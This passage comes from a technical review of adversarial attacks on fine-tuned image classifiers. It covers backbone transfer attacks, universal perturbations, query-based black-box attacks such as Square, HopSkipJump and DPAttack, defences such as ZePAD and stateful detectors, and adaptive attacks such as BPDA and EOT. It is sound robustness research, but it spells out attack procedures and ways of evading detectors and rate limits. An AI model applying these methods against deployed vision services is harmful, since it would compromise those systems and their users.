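For each pair of surrogate and target, the gap is the success rate of a white-box attack on the target minus that of the transferred attack. The gap was largest when the surrogate's tuning mode was wrong, for example when the attacker had trained only a head but the developer had trained every weight. Training the surrogate on the wrong dataset had the next largest effect, and the number of layers in the head mattered least. This order makes sense because the tuning mode determines whether the target still computes the same features as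 the public backbone, while the depth of the head affects only how the target processes those features.

Attacks from surrogates were nearly as effective as white-box attacks when the target's backbone was frozen. They were much less effective when the target was fully fine-tuned, and anything else the attacker knew then made little difference. Attacks were also less effective on the pets and flowers datasets than on the two CIFAR datasets.

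The backbone attack did better than attacks from almost all the surrogates. One test used a ResNet-50 backbone and two sets of fine-tuned models that differed only in batch size, with one set as targets and the other as surrogates. On average, the backbone attack transferred at least as well as attacks from these surrogates. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the target.

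However, the surrogates came from the same backbone, so both attackers had its weights. The experiment shows that an attacker with the backbone gains little by copying the developer's training recipe, but not how well an attacker would do with the recipe alone.

Arakelyan and colleagues' success rates include test images that the target would have got wrong without an attack. Their average rates on CIFAR-100 run from 64% to 99%, and the highest are for AlexNet, a small, old network, pretrained by adding colour to grey photographs. These models may have been poor classifiers even before the attack, but the table doesn't give their ordinary accuracy. Arakelyan and colleagues also don't state a value for ε or compare the attack with random noise, which did half the damage in *Headless Horseman*.

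### How much protection full fine-tuning gives

Arakelyan and colleagues write that the backbone attack, unlike attacks from surrogates, is highly effective whether the developer trained only the head or the whole network. Pulfer and colleagues got very different results. They made three classifiers from each of three backbones, one with the backbone frozen, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. They then attacked each public backbone and passed the resulting images to its three classifiers. Each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, and the typical change was about 2.5/255.

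| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

The figures are accuracies under attack on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart. The MAE backbone learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and MSN learned to give a partly hidden image the same features as another view of it. LoRA gave little protection against the attacks, while full fine-tuning removed most of their effect. The fully fine-tuned DINOv2 model was more accurate on attacked images than the frozen one was on clean images (90.5%).

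The results of a third experiment are closer to those of Arakelyan and colleagues. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) made images whose features resemble those of a picture the attacker has chosen. They fully fine-tuned six small encoders on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then tested them on attack images computed with the original encoders. Depending on the encoder, 84% to 100% of the attack images still received the chosen picture's class.

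The amount of fine-tuning could explain the disagreement. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has well over a million training images, while STL-10 has 5,000 labelled ones. A short fine-tuning run on a small dataset may leave the backbone almost unchanged. Lei and colleagues explain their own result this way, but they don't report how much the encoder's weights changed. The attack budgets also differed, and a larger budget could make up for some change in the weights. Updating every weight may therefore not protect a model fine-tuned on a few thousand images.

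Even where full fine-tuning stops these attacks, the model can still be fragile, as white-box tests by Li and colleagues showed. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights, or estimated the gradient another way, could exploit that weakness.

### The comparison with black-box attacks

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack given "a sizeable query and iteration budget". That attack was Square, which they allowed ten queries per image, 1/500 of its limit in AutoAttack. They write elsewhere in the paper that black-box methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

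Ten queries are too few for a random search to make much progress. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that an attacker with the backbone and no queries does better than one with ten queries and no backbone. This could matter for a service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests. It doesn't show that backbone attacks are stronger than black-box attacks in general. A fair test of that would have plotted Square's success against the number of queries.

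### One image against several tasks

Developers use the same backbone for many tasks, and an attack on its features can damage all of them at once. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on the small DINOv2 model with two heads, one that classified the objects in an image and one that outlined them. An attack designed for the outlining head cut its score from 81.4 to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. An attack on the backbone's features, made without either head, cut the outlining score to 11.6 and classification accuracy to 0.1%.

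The most effective version attacked the patch tokens, the feature vectors for each image patch. Attacking only the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, was less effective and left classification accuracy at 7.9%.

CLIP was just as vulnerable. It can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing an image's features with those of written class names. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, the attack by Pulfer and colleagues reduced CLIP's accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. The attack used neither the class names nor CLIP's text encoder.

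Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, also aimed to disturb the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. Their loss multiplies the original weights by the new ones and sums the results, so lowering it shifts attention to patches the model had neglected. They combined this with a loss meant to change the final features. The combined loss as printed would pull the features back towards the original, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

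With ε = 2/255, the combined attack fooled three vision transformers on 97.4% to 98.4% of ImageNetV2 images. Changing only the features fooled them on 96.5% to 98.1%, and disturbing only the attention fooled them on 83.5% to 86.4%. For classification, adding the attention loss therefore gained less than one point. PGD with the correct labels fooled them on 99.8% or more, so the attack was only slightly less effective without labels.

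These attacks work best when the attacker computes them on the same backbone the classifier uses. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on iBOT, another transformer pretrained without labels, and tested them on classifiers with different backbones. They allowed a typical change of about 6.4/255, two and a half times their usual amount. Accuracy under attack was 0.1% with iBOT as the classifier's backbone, but 49.5% with MAE, 75.1% with MSN and 85.5% with DINOv2.

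Replacing plain PGD with SIA, an attack designed to transfer between models, reduced these three figures to 13.5%, 17.9% and 39.2%. An attacker who guesses the wrong backbone can therefore still do serious damage, but needs a larger change to the image and a better algorithm. Pulfer and colleagues also report that resizing or flipping an attacked image can undo their attack.

### One perturbation for many images

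The attacks described so far run a new search for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker computes once and adds to any image. To make one for a backbone, the attacker looks for a pattern δ, with no value larger than ε, that moves g(x + δ) away from g(x) for as many images x as possible. This requires some images, but they can come from a different dataset than the target's.

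Ban and Dong described such patterns in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). Their method increases the activity of the network's early layers, which fine-tuning tends to change least. AdvEncoder (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator network to produce the pattern. Neither method needs the pretraining data or knowledge of the later task.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, tested AdvEncoder on 11 small encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, using six classification tasks and ε = 10/255. The attacker's images also came from CIFAR-10. Average accuracy fell by 30 to 71 points, depending on the task. The pretraining method also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 10% for one encoder and 47% for another, although both were above 90% on clean images.

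These attacks only push features away from where they were, so the attacker can't choose the resulting class. The attack that Lei, Yang and colleagues published in May 2026 lets the attacker choose it without knowing the task. The attacker picks a target picture, called a threat image, and trains a generator to alter any other image so that its features match the target's. If two images have identical features, every head must give them the same class. In the two-feature example, the attacker would pick a picture whose features are (1, 2), and the attack would move the features there instead of to (3, −2).

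The generator's loss has two terms:

2 · (distance between the features of the altered image and those of the target picture) + (size of the change to the image)

An attack counts as successful if the classifier gives the altered image the same class as the target picture. Attacks almost always succeeded when the attacker's images and the target's task both came from CIFAR-10. When the attacker had CIFAR-10 images and the task was Animals-10, a set of animal photographs, the success rate averaged 61% across ten encoders, ranging from 21% to 98%. Against CLIP, the success rate was between 68% and 100%.

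The generator produces a different perturbation for each image, so this attack is not strictly universal. Lei and colleagues also tried a single shared pattern, which succeeded on only 9% of Animals-10 images, compared with nearly 100% for the generator. A shared pattern can push many images away from their own features, but moving them all to one point is much harder.

Lei and colleagues describe a limit ε on the change but don't state its value. They report that giving more weight to the feature term made the changes noticeable, which a tight limit would have prevented. Their success rates therefore can't be compared with results at 8/255 or below.

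### Defences and what they cost

*PubDef* (Sitawarin et al., 2023) defends against this kind of attacker by training a classifier on adversarial examples computed on several public models. On ImageNet, the classifier kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack tested, compared with 36% for the best model with ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 78%, slightly below the 80% of an undefended model. But PubDef protects only against transfer from public models, so these scores are little evidence of how well it resists attackers who query the classifier or obtain its weights.

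Gen-AF (Zhou et al., 2024) fine-tunes the encoder itself on adversarial examples and must repeat this for every new task. Lei, Yang and Zhang report that it raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, a 13-point drop that would be too large for many uses.

The figures before the defence are doubtful, however. The figures after it match a test by Lei and colleagues on STL-10, using an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, but they report that the undefended model in that test had a clean accuracy of 66.14% and a robust accuracy of 46.23%. Compared with that baseline, Gen-AF raised robust accuracy by 16 points without reducing clean accuracy.

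Lei, Yang and Zhang published their own defence, ZePAD, in February 2026 and describe it as "zero-sacrifice". It replaces the single encoder with three, each with its own head. The developer fine-tunes two public encoders on adversarial examples and trains the third on clean images from the task. ZePAD averages the three predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. The table shows average accuracy for the 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, with and without the AdvEncoder attack.

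| Task | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | ZePAD, clean | ZePAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 22.4% | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| STL-10 | 82.6% | 52.0% | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Animals-10 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 98.1% | 88.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.2% | 17.2% | 94.5% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1% | 33.2% | 73.4% | 62.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4% | 13.1% | 94.6% | 87.0% |

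ZePAD's large gains in clean accuracy come from an uneven comparison. The undefended model has one encoder, trained on CIFAR-10, while ZePAD has three, including one trained on the task's own images. Clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 but rose by 28 points on house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-10 images. An undefended group of three encoders would have been a fairer baseline.

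Lei and colleagues did run such a group in one experiment on Animals-10. Without any adversarial training, the three encoders together raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and adversarial training then raised it to 74.7%. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't targeted. The defence can also reduce clean accuracy, which fell by 3.8 points for one encoder on CIFAR-10. ZePAD also takes about a third more time per image and more than twice the memory.

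Lei and colleagues did not test ZePAD against an attack designed around it, such as one computed through all three encoders and the rule that combines them. They describe one experiment as white-box, but the attacker has only the two public encoders and uses existing attacks such as AdvEncoder. On four of the six tasks, ZePAD's average accuracy was higher against this attacker than against the less-informed one, including on CIFAR-10 (80.1%, up from 78.3%). This suggests that the attacker made poor use of the extra knowledge, though the two experiments used somewhat different sets of encoders, which may account for part of the difference.

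The combining rule is also an obvious target. It weights each encoder's prediction in proportion to m · e^(3(m − 0.5)), where m is the highest probability that the encoder's head gives to any class. Suppose the two robust encoders each give the correct class a probability of 0.5, while the third gives a wrong class 0.99. The third encoder receives 81% of the weight, and the wrong class wins with a combined probability of at least 0.80.

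An attacker could therefore focus on making the third encoder confidently wrong. ZePAD relies on that encoder having low confidence on adversarial images. Lei and colleagues observed this for existing attacks, but none of those attacks tried to make the encoder confident. The third encoder isn't public, so the attacker would have to train a substitute on similar images and rely on transfer. Until someone tries this, ZePAD's scores are an upper limit on its accuracy against an attacker who knows how it works.

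## Attacks that only query the deployed model

An attacker who can't identify the public backbone can still send an image to the finished classifier, alter it based on the reply and send it again until the prediction changes. The number of queries this takes depends heavily on what the reply contains. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested three cases on an ImageNet classifier. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class while changing each pixel value by at most ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

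The median successful attack took 11,550 queries when the model returned scores for all classes, 49,624 when it returned only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. Success rates were 99.2%, 93.6% and 90%, respectively. One commercial service at the time charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so the median attack would have cost about $22 per image with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the top label.

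### Attacks that use the scores

An attacker who sees the model's scores can compute the loss for any image but not its gradient. The simplest way to estimate the gradient is by finite differences, where the attacker raises one pixel value slightly, queries the model again, and divides the change in the loss by the change in the pixel value. Repeating this for every pixel and colour channel of a 224-by-224 image takes over 150,000 queries for a single gradient.

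Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at once in random directions. Written for the loss L, their estimate is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

Here each uᵢ is an image of normally distributed noise, σ is a small number and the sum runs over n images. Each term takes two queries. It adds some of uᵢ to the estimate if the loss rises along uᵢ and subtracts some if the loss falls. The average over many random directions approaches the true gradient. The attacker then runs ordinary PGD with the estimate in place of the gradient.

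A gradient estimate from a few queries is poor. With n = 50 and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(50/150,528), or 0.018, an angle of about 89 degrees. Each step therefore increases the attack's objective only slightly, and the attack needs many steps.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, abandoned gradient estimates altogether. Their attack, which is also the black-box component of AutoAttack, works by random search:

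1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour value by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change inside the square to either +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the lead of the correct class over the next highest class, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

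On a 224-by-224 image, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels across to about 3. Their shape matters because a convolutional network processes small square patches, and a solid square changes many whole patches at once. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, the attack took 73 queries on average. Scattering the same number of altered pixels at random, with random signs, raised the average to 401.

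### Attacks that use only the label

If the model returns only a label, small changes to a correctly classified image usually give the attacker no information, because the label stays the same. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) solves this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original picture. To make the model predict a chosen class, the attacker starts from a real picture of that class.

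At each step, the attack moves the image sideways, in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, and then slightly closer to the original. If the model still misclassifies the image, the attack keeps the move. Otherwise, it undoes it. The image moves along the decision boundary, the border between the regions where the model is right and wrong, while the visible change shrinks. The attack also adjusts its step size so that the model still misclassifies the image after about half of the sideways moves.

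The Boundary Attack is slow. On ResNet-50, it used 1.2 million queries per image to converge fully, although the changes to the image became hard to see much earlier. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

One source of waste is that the Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected move except that it failed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack repeats three operations:

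1. **Find the boundary.** Query the image halfway between the current misclassified image and the original, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. This is a binary search.
2. **Estimate its direction.** From a point x on the boundary, make B small random moves δu and query each one. Let φ be +1 if the model gets the result wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average of φ(x + δu) · u points away from the region where the model is right.
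3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move in that direction, halving the step until the model gets the image wrong. Then return to the first operation, which brings the image back towards the original.

B starts at 100 and grows as the attack proceeds. The table gives the median largest pixel change on an ImageNet ResNet-50, in units of 1/255, when any wrong class counts as a success.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
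|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 4.3 |
| 20,000 | 7.7 | 1.8 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) rather than the largest change. But when Chen and colleagues measured ℓ2 distance, HopSkipJump's was still smaller, by a factor of about 14 at 5,000 queries. Making the model predict a chosen class was much harder, and HopSkipJump's median change for that task was 23/255 after 20,000 queries.

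### Success where PGD fails

These attacks never use the model's own gradients, so a model whose gradients are useless can still be easy to attack. In the earlier example, multiplying all the class scores by 100 left PGD with a gradient of zero but changed no prediction. A label-only attack would get the same labels before and after the scaling, so it would find the same adversarial examples.

Brendel and colleagues tested a real defence of this type, defensive distillation, which makes a network so confident that the gradient of its loss vanishes. FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack fooled them with changes almost as small as those it needed for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about 50% larger in ℓ2 distance than for ordinary networks.

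Attacks that don't use gradients can still fail where PGD fails. Finite differences estimate the same slope that PGD follows, so a flat loss defeats them too. Square changes each pixel value inside a square by up to 2ε, and these larger jumps can cross a flat region that small probes never leave. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed the difference on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, using an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. Measured robust accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 36.0% after 100 restarts, and 2.4% under a single run of Square. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left it at 94.9% because it tried only perturbations that change every pixel by the same small amount.

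PGD also changes every pixel at once, which can leave it stuck at a point where no small combined move raises the loss. *GreedyPixel* (2025) avoids this by trying all eight combinations of +ε and −ε on the three colour channels of one pixel, keeping the best, then moving to the next pixel. One pass over a 224-by-224 image would take about 400,000 queries. The paper's limit of 20,000 covers only 5% of the pixels, so the attack uses a surrogate model to choose which pixels to try first.

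### Defences that stop the search but leave the weakness

A defence can defeat a query attack by making the model's replies less informative, without removing any adversarial examples. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the class scores by a random factor. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 points and the attacker finds a change that reduces the lead to 3.9. If the factor is 1 for the first query and 1.2 for the second, the attacker sees the lead rise from 4 to 4.68 and discards a useful change.

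Scaling the scores by a positive factor never changes which class scores highest. The defended model therefore makes the same mistakes as before, and label-only attacks and attacks computed on the public backbone work as well as they did. The paper claims protection only against score-based attacks.

Randomness that changes the predicted labels can also disrupt label-only attacks. HopSkipJump's binary search relies on consistent labels, and one wrong label makes it continue in the wrong half of the interval. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers whose labels vary at random, so a failed HopSkipJump run is weak evidence that such a classifier is robust.

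A small query budget has a similar effect on measured robustness. In Chen and colleagues' experiment at ε = 4/255, most images survived the attack after 1,000 queries, but most had failed after 20,000 queries to the same model. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes a limit of 10,000 queries as common practice. Robust accuracy figures from query attacks should therefore be reported with the query limit as well as ε.

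*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) considers services where some queries count more than others against the attacker's budget, as might happen if certain images triggered a review of the account. The paper tested SurFree, a label-only attack, on the same vision transformer in two cases, each with a total budget of 1,000 units. When the queries that counted more used two units each, the median ℓ2 change was 9.3. When they used 100 units each, it was 70.4, which is large enough to be obvious.

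### What is known about fine-tuned classifiers

The most direct evidence comes from *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022). In its two-stage attack, the attacker knows that the target started from an ImageNet network but may not know which one.

In the first stage, the attacker trains a generator on ImageNet pictures to fool a public ImageNet network, the source model. The generator's encoder E compresses a picture x into a short vector z = E(x), and its decoder D turns z into a perturbation. The adversarial image is

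x′ = x + ε · tanh(D(z))

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than ε.

In the second stage, the attacker adjusts z, using the target's scores to estimate which direction helps. Searching over this short vector takes far fewer queries than searching over all the pixels, because the decoder produces only patterns like those that fooled the source model. The source model's gradient also guides the search, but computing it requires a label, and the target's classes differ from ImageNet's. For each target class, Zhang and colleagues use the source model's average prediction over pictures of that class as the label. For "alarm clock", the average was 54% analog clock, 14% stopwatch and 8% wall clock.

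The targets were VGG16 networks fine-tuned on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles. Each style had between 1,941 and 3,551 training images. The attacks used ε = 8/255 and at most 2,100 queries per image, and an attack succeeded if the model predicted any wrong class. Zhang and colleagues report success as a share of all test images, but the table shows it as a share of the images the model classified correctly. "Generator" means the first stage alone, without queries.

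| Style | Generator, same architecture | With queries | Mean queries | Generator, different architecture | With queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 91% | 99% | 68 | 29% | 96% | 301 |
| Clipart | 21% | 64% | 1,018 | 11% | 60% | 1,157 |
| Product | 94% | 99% | 51 | 47% | 96% | 227 |
| Real World | 94% | 98% | 73 | 44% | 95% | 286 |

When the attacker's model had the same architecture as the deployed one, transfer alone accounted for most of the attack's success on three of the four styles, and queries added the rest. Transfer alone mostly failed when the attacker used a ResNet-50 instead, but with queries the attack almost always succeeded. Clipart was the hardest style in both cases, probably because drawings look least like ImageNet photographs and the generator's patterns suit them less well.

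Searching over the compressed z instead of pixels also helped. On Art, with the right architecture, it raised success from 72% to 99% and cut the mean number of queries from 989 to 68. Making the target model predict "TV" was harder, and with the wrong architecture it worked on only 17% to 51% of images.

These query counts probably treat each failed attack as having used all 2,100 queries. The "TV" attack on Clipart averaged 1,894 queries with a 17% success rate, which would be surprising if the average covered only successes. Studies that count only successes report lower figures for the same performance. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as assuming only a fine-tuned target and access to the source data, but it also uses the target's scores and labelled pictures of the target's classes.

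Apart from this study, there is little evidence on ordinary fine-tuned classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested only two convolutional architectures as targets and didn't run Square or any label-only attack. Arakelyan and colleagues compared many more fine-tuned models but gave Square only ten queries. Liu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of 55 ImageNet models used white-box and transfer attacks but no query attacks. *LORE* (2025) ran Square on CLIP encoders, but only after adversarial fine-tuning, so it tested a defence.

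None of these studies compares linear probing, LoRA and full fine-tuning under the same query attack. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning removed most of the effect of backbone attacks because it changed the features the attacker had relied on. Query attacks such as Square and HopSkipJump don't rely on those features, so we have no reason to expect it to protect against them as well. Li and colleagues' white-box tests found adversarial examples for most images at ε = 1/255, but we don't know how many queries it would take to find them. Most query studies allow changes eight to thirteen times as large.

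### Newer attacks on transformers and commercial services

Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries than HopSkipJump. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which searches over patterns of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel value. The attack adds a pattern to the image at increasing strength and notes the strength at which the label changes. It then flips the signs in part of the pattern and keeps the new pattern if the label changes at a lower strength. DPAttack builds its first pattern from the typical frequencies in the image, without any queries, and this pattern is often good enough. One version fooled ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries.

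The table compares DPAttack with Square at ε = 0.05, where any wrong class counts as a success. Both sets of figures cover only successful attacks, and every success rate was at least 99.7%.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Target | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | VGG-16 | 1 | 31 |
| Square | Scores | ResNet-50 | 11 | 73 |
| Square | Scores | Inception-v3 | 24 | 197 |
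| DPAttack | Label | ResNet-50 | 39 | 180 |
| DPAttack | Label | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 103 | 1,555 |

On ResNet-50, hiding the scores thus multiplied the number of queries needed by two to four, although the two studies used different images. For CLIP, a minority of difficult images raised the mean far above the median. DPAttack fooled CLIP on 50% of images within 100 queries and on 78.5% within 1,000. This CLIP model was not fine-tuned for a new task.

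DPAttack's advantage over older attacks is less certain than its paper suggests. The paper reports that HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries at ε = 13/255. But in Chen and colleagues' test, HopSkipJump needed to change half of the images by no more than 4.3/255 after the same number of queries. The DPAttack paper may have used a version of HopSkipJump that minimises a different distance. Its comparison with ADBA, the strongest earlier attack it tested, is more convincing. At 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images and ADBA on 22.5%.

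Attackers who train a model in advance can now also reach a chosen class with fewer queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports 64% success against DeiT-Base, an ImageNet transformer, with an average of 60 queries. Query counts don't include this training or the computation during the attack, which can be considerable. The reinforcement-learning attack mentioned above, for example, updates one of its networks 120 times per query.

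Results on commercial services are similar. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision give a chosen wrong answer with ε = 0.1, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their images took about 20,000 queries. DPAttack needed 10 to 20 queries per success on services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. Much of that difference comes from DPAttack's easier goal, which was to produce any wrong label. *DP-TRAE* (2025) fooled Baidu's service on 46 of 50 images by starting from a perturbation computed on a surrogate model, and many images needed few queries or none. These companies don't disclose how they built their models, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning makes a classifier easier to attack.

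Rate limits slow an attack but don't stop it. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. An attack with 20,000 queries would take nearly 17 hours on the free tier and 33 minutes on a paid one. An attack with 20 queries would take a minute or less on either. The attacker may also need the altered images to survive compression, evade detection and look unchanged. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested Square and SimBA, another score-based attack, on these three criteria and found that each did well on some at the expense of others.

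### Detecting suspicious queries

Most query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. A stateful defence therefore stores a compact description of every recent query and compares each new query with them. If two are more similar than a set threshold, the service can reject the query or ban the account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea and reported that it still worked against attackers who disguised their queries. Blacklight, a later detector, cut the success of some leading attacks to 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

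These results did not hold against attackers who adapted more carefully. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes attackers who first use some queries to learn which inputs the detector counts as similar, then space out the rest to stay below its threshold. These attacks did much better than standard ones against four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. In 2026, a randomised version of DPAttack also got past Blacklight, with none of its attacks detected.

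Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more attackers but also flag more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) found that most of Blacklight's false alarms came from still frames from cameras, which resemble each other even when no one is attacking. Its own two-stage detector caught about as many attacks as Blacklight. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time causes both the false alarms and the weakness against attackers who adapt. Either kind of detector can at best make the search harder, and it has very few queries to compare when an attacker needs only ten.

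## Attacks designed around a specific defence

Adaptive attacks have evaded Blacklight and other query detectors. Researchers also use them to test defences inside the classifier. Many published defences have failed these tests because they made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

### Why gradients fail and how attackers repair them

PGD works only if the gradient leads towards an adversarial example. The design of some defences prevents this, a kind of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call "obfuscated gradients". Their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describes several causes and a way to get around each.

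One reason PGD can fail is that the defence includes a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/8 to remove small perturbations. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD's steps leave the image unchanged. Adversarial examples still exist, because a small change to a value near the midpoint between two levels can shift the rounded value by 1/8.

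The attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding step with a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker computes the prediction f(g(x)) with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged, which means taking the gradient of f at g(x). Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the stand-in for the prediction as well was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

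Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence randomly resizes the image or adds noise to it, each gradient is correct only for that one random draw. The attacker can average the gradients over n draws:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L( tᵢ(x), y )

Here each tᵢ is one random version of the defence's transformation. Averaging the gradient over these versions is called expectation over transformation (EOT). PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and averaging makes that sign more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, and an average of 100 draws has it 84% of the time.

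Defences that run a long loop before classifying, such as repeatedly adjusting the image, can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching over something other than the pixels. For example, if the defence replaces each image with the closest picture that a generator network can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs, because the generator's pictures pass through the defence unchanged.

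When the loss is saturated, as in the earlier example of class scores multiplied by 100, the attacker needs a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Sometimes deleting a line of code is enough to break a defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that passed its output through log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but made the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing that step broke the defence.

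### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy within the budgets the designers had chosen. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. They calculate that an ideal version of it would have kept 0%, and attribute the difference to flaws in the real one that hindered their attack.

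The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

Defence designers then began to run adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences to cover a range of ideas, and broke or substantially weakened every one using existing techniques. The designers had often reused attacks that broke earlier defences, without considering how to adapt them to their own.

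One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes the loss change abruptly. Each layer keeps its largest values, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient describes the loss only up to the next jump. The designers reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, or 50.0% with adversarial training.

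Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it, so the defence had removed the protection that adversarial training gives on its own.

Another defence, "The Odds are Odd", failed because its designers had tested it using an attack with the wrong loss. It flags an image as adversarial if random noise changes the class scores too much, or in an unusual way. The designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had averaged PGD's gradients over the noise, but the loss still maximised the model's confidence in a wrong class, which also sets off the detector.

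Tramèr and colleagues gave PGD a different goal, which was to minimise

‖ z(x′) − z(x*) ‖²

where z gives the class scores and x* is an ordinary image from another class. The altered image then gets the scores of a normal picture, neither too confident nor too close to the boundary. The detector caught 17% of these images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

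The simplest attack in the paper needs no perturbation. One randomised classifier got ordinary images wrong on 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier got it wrong. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 64%.

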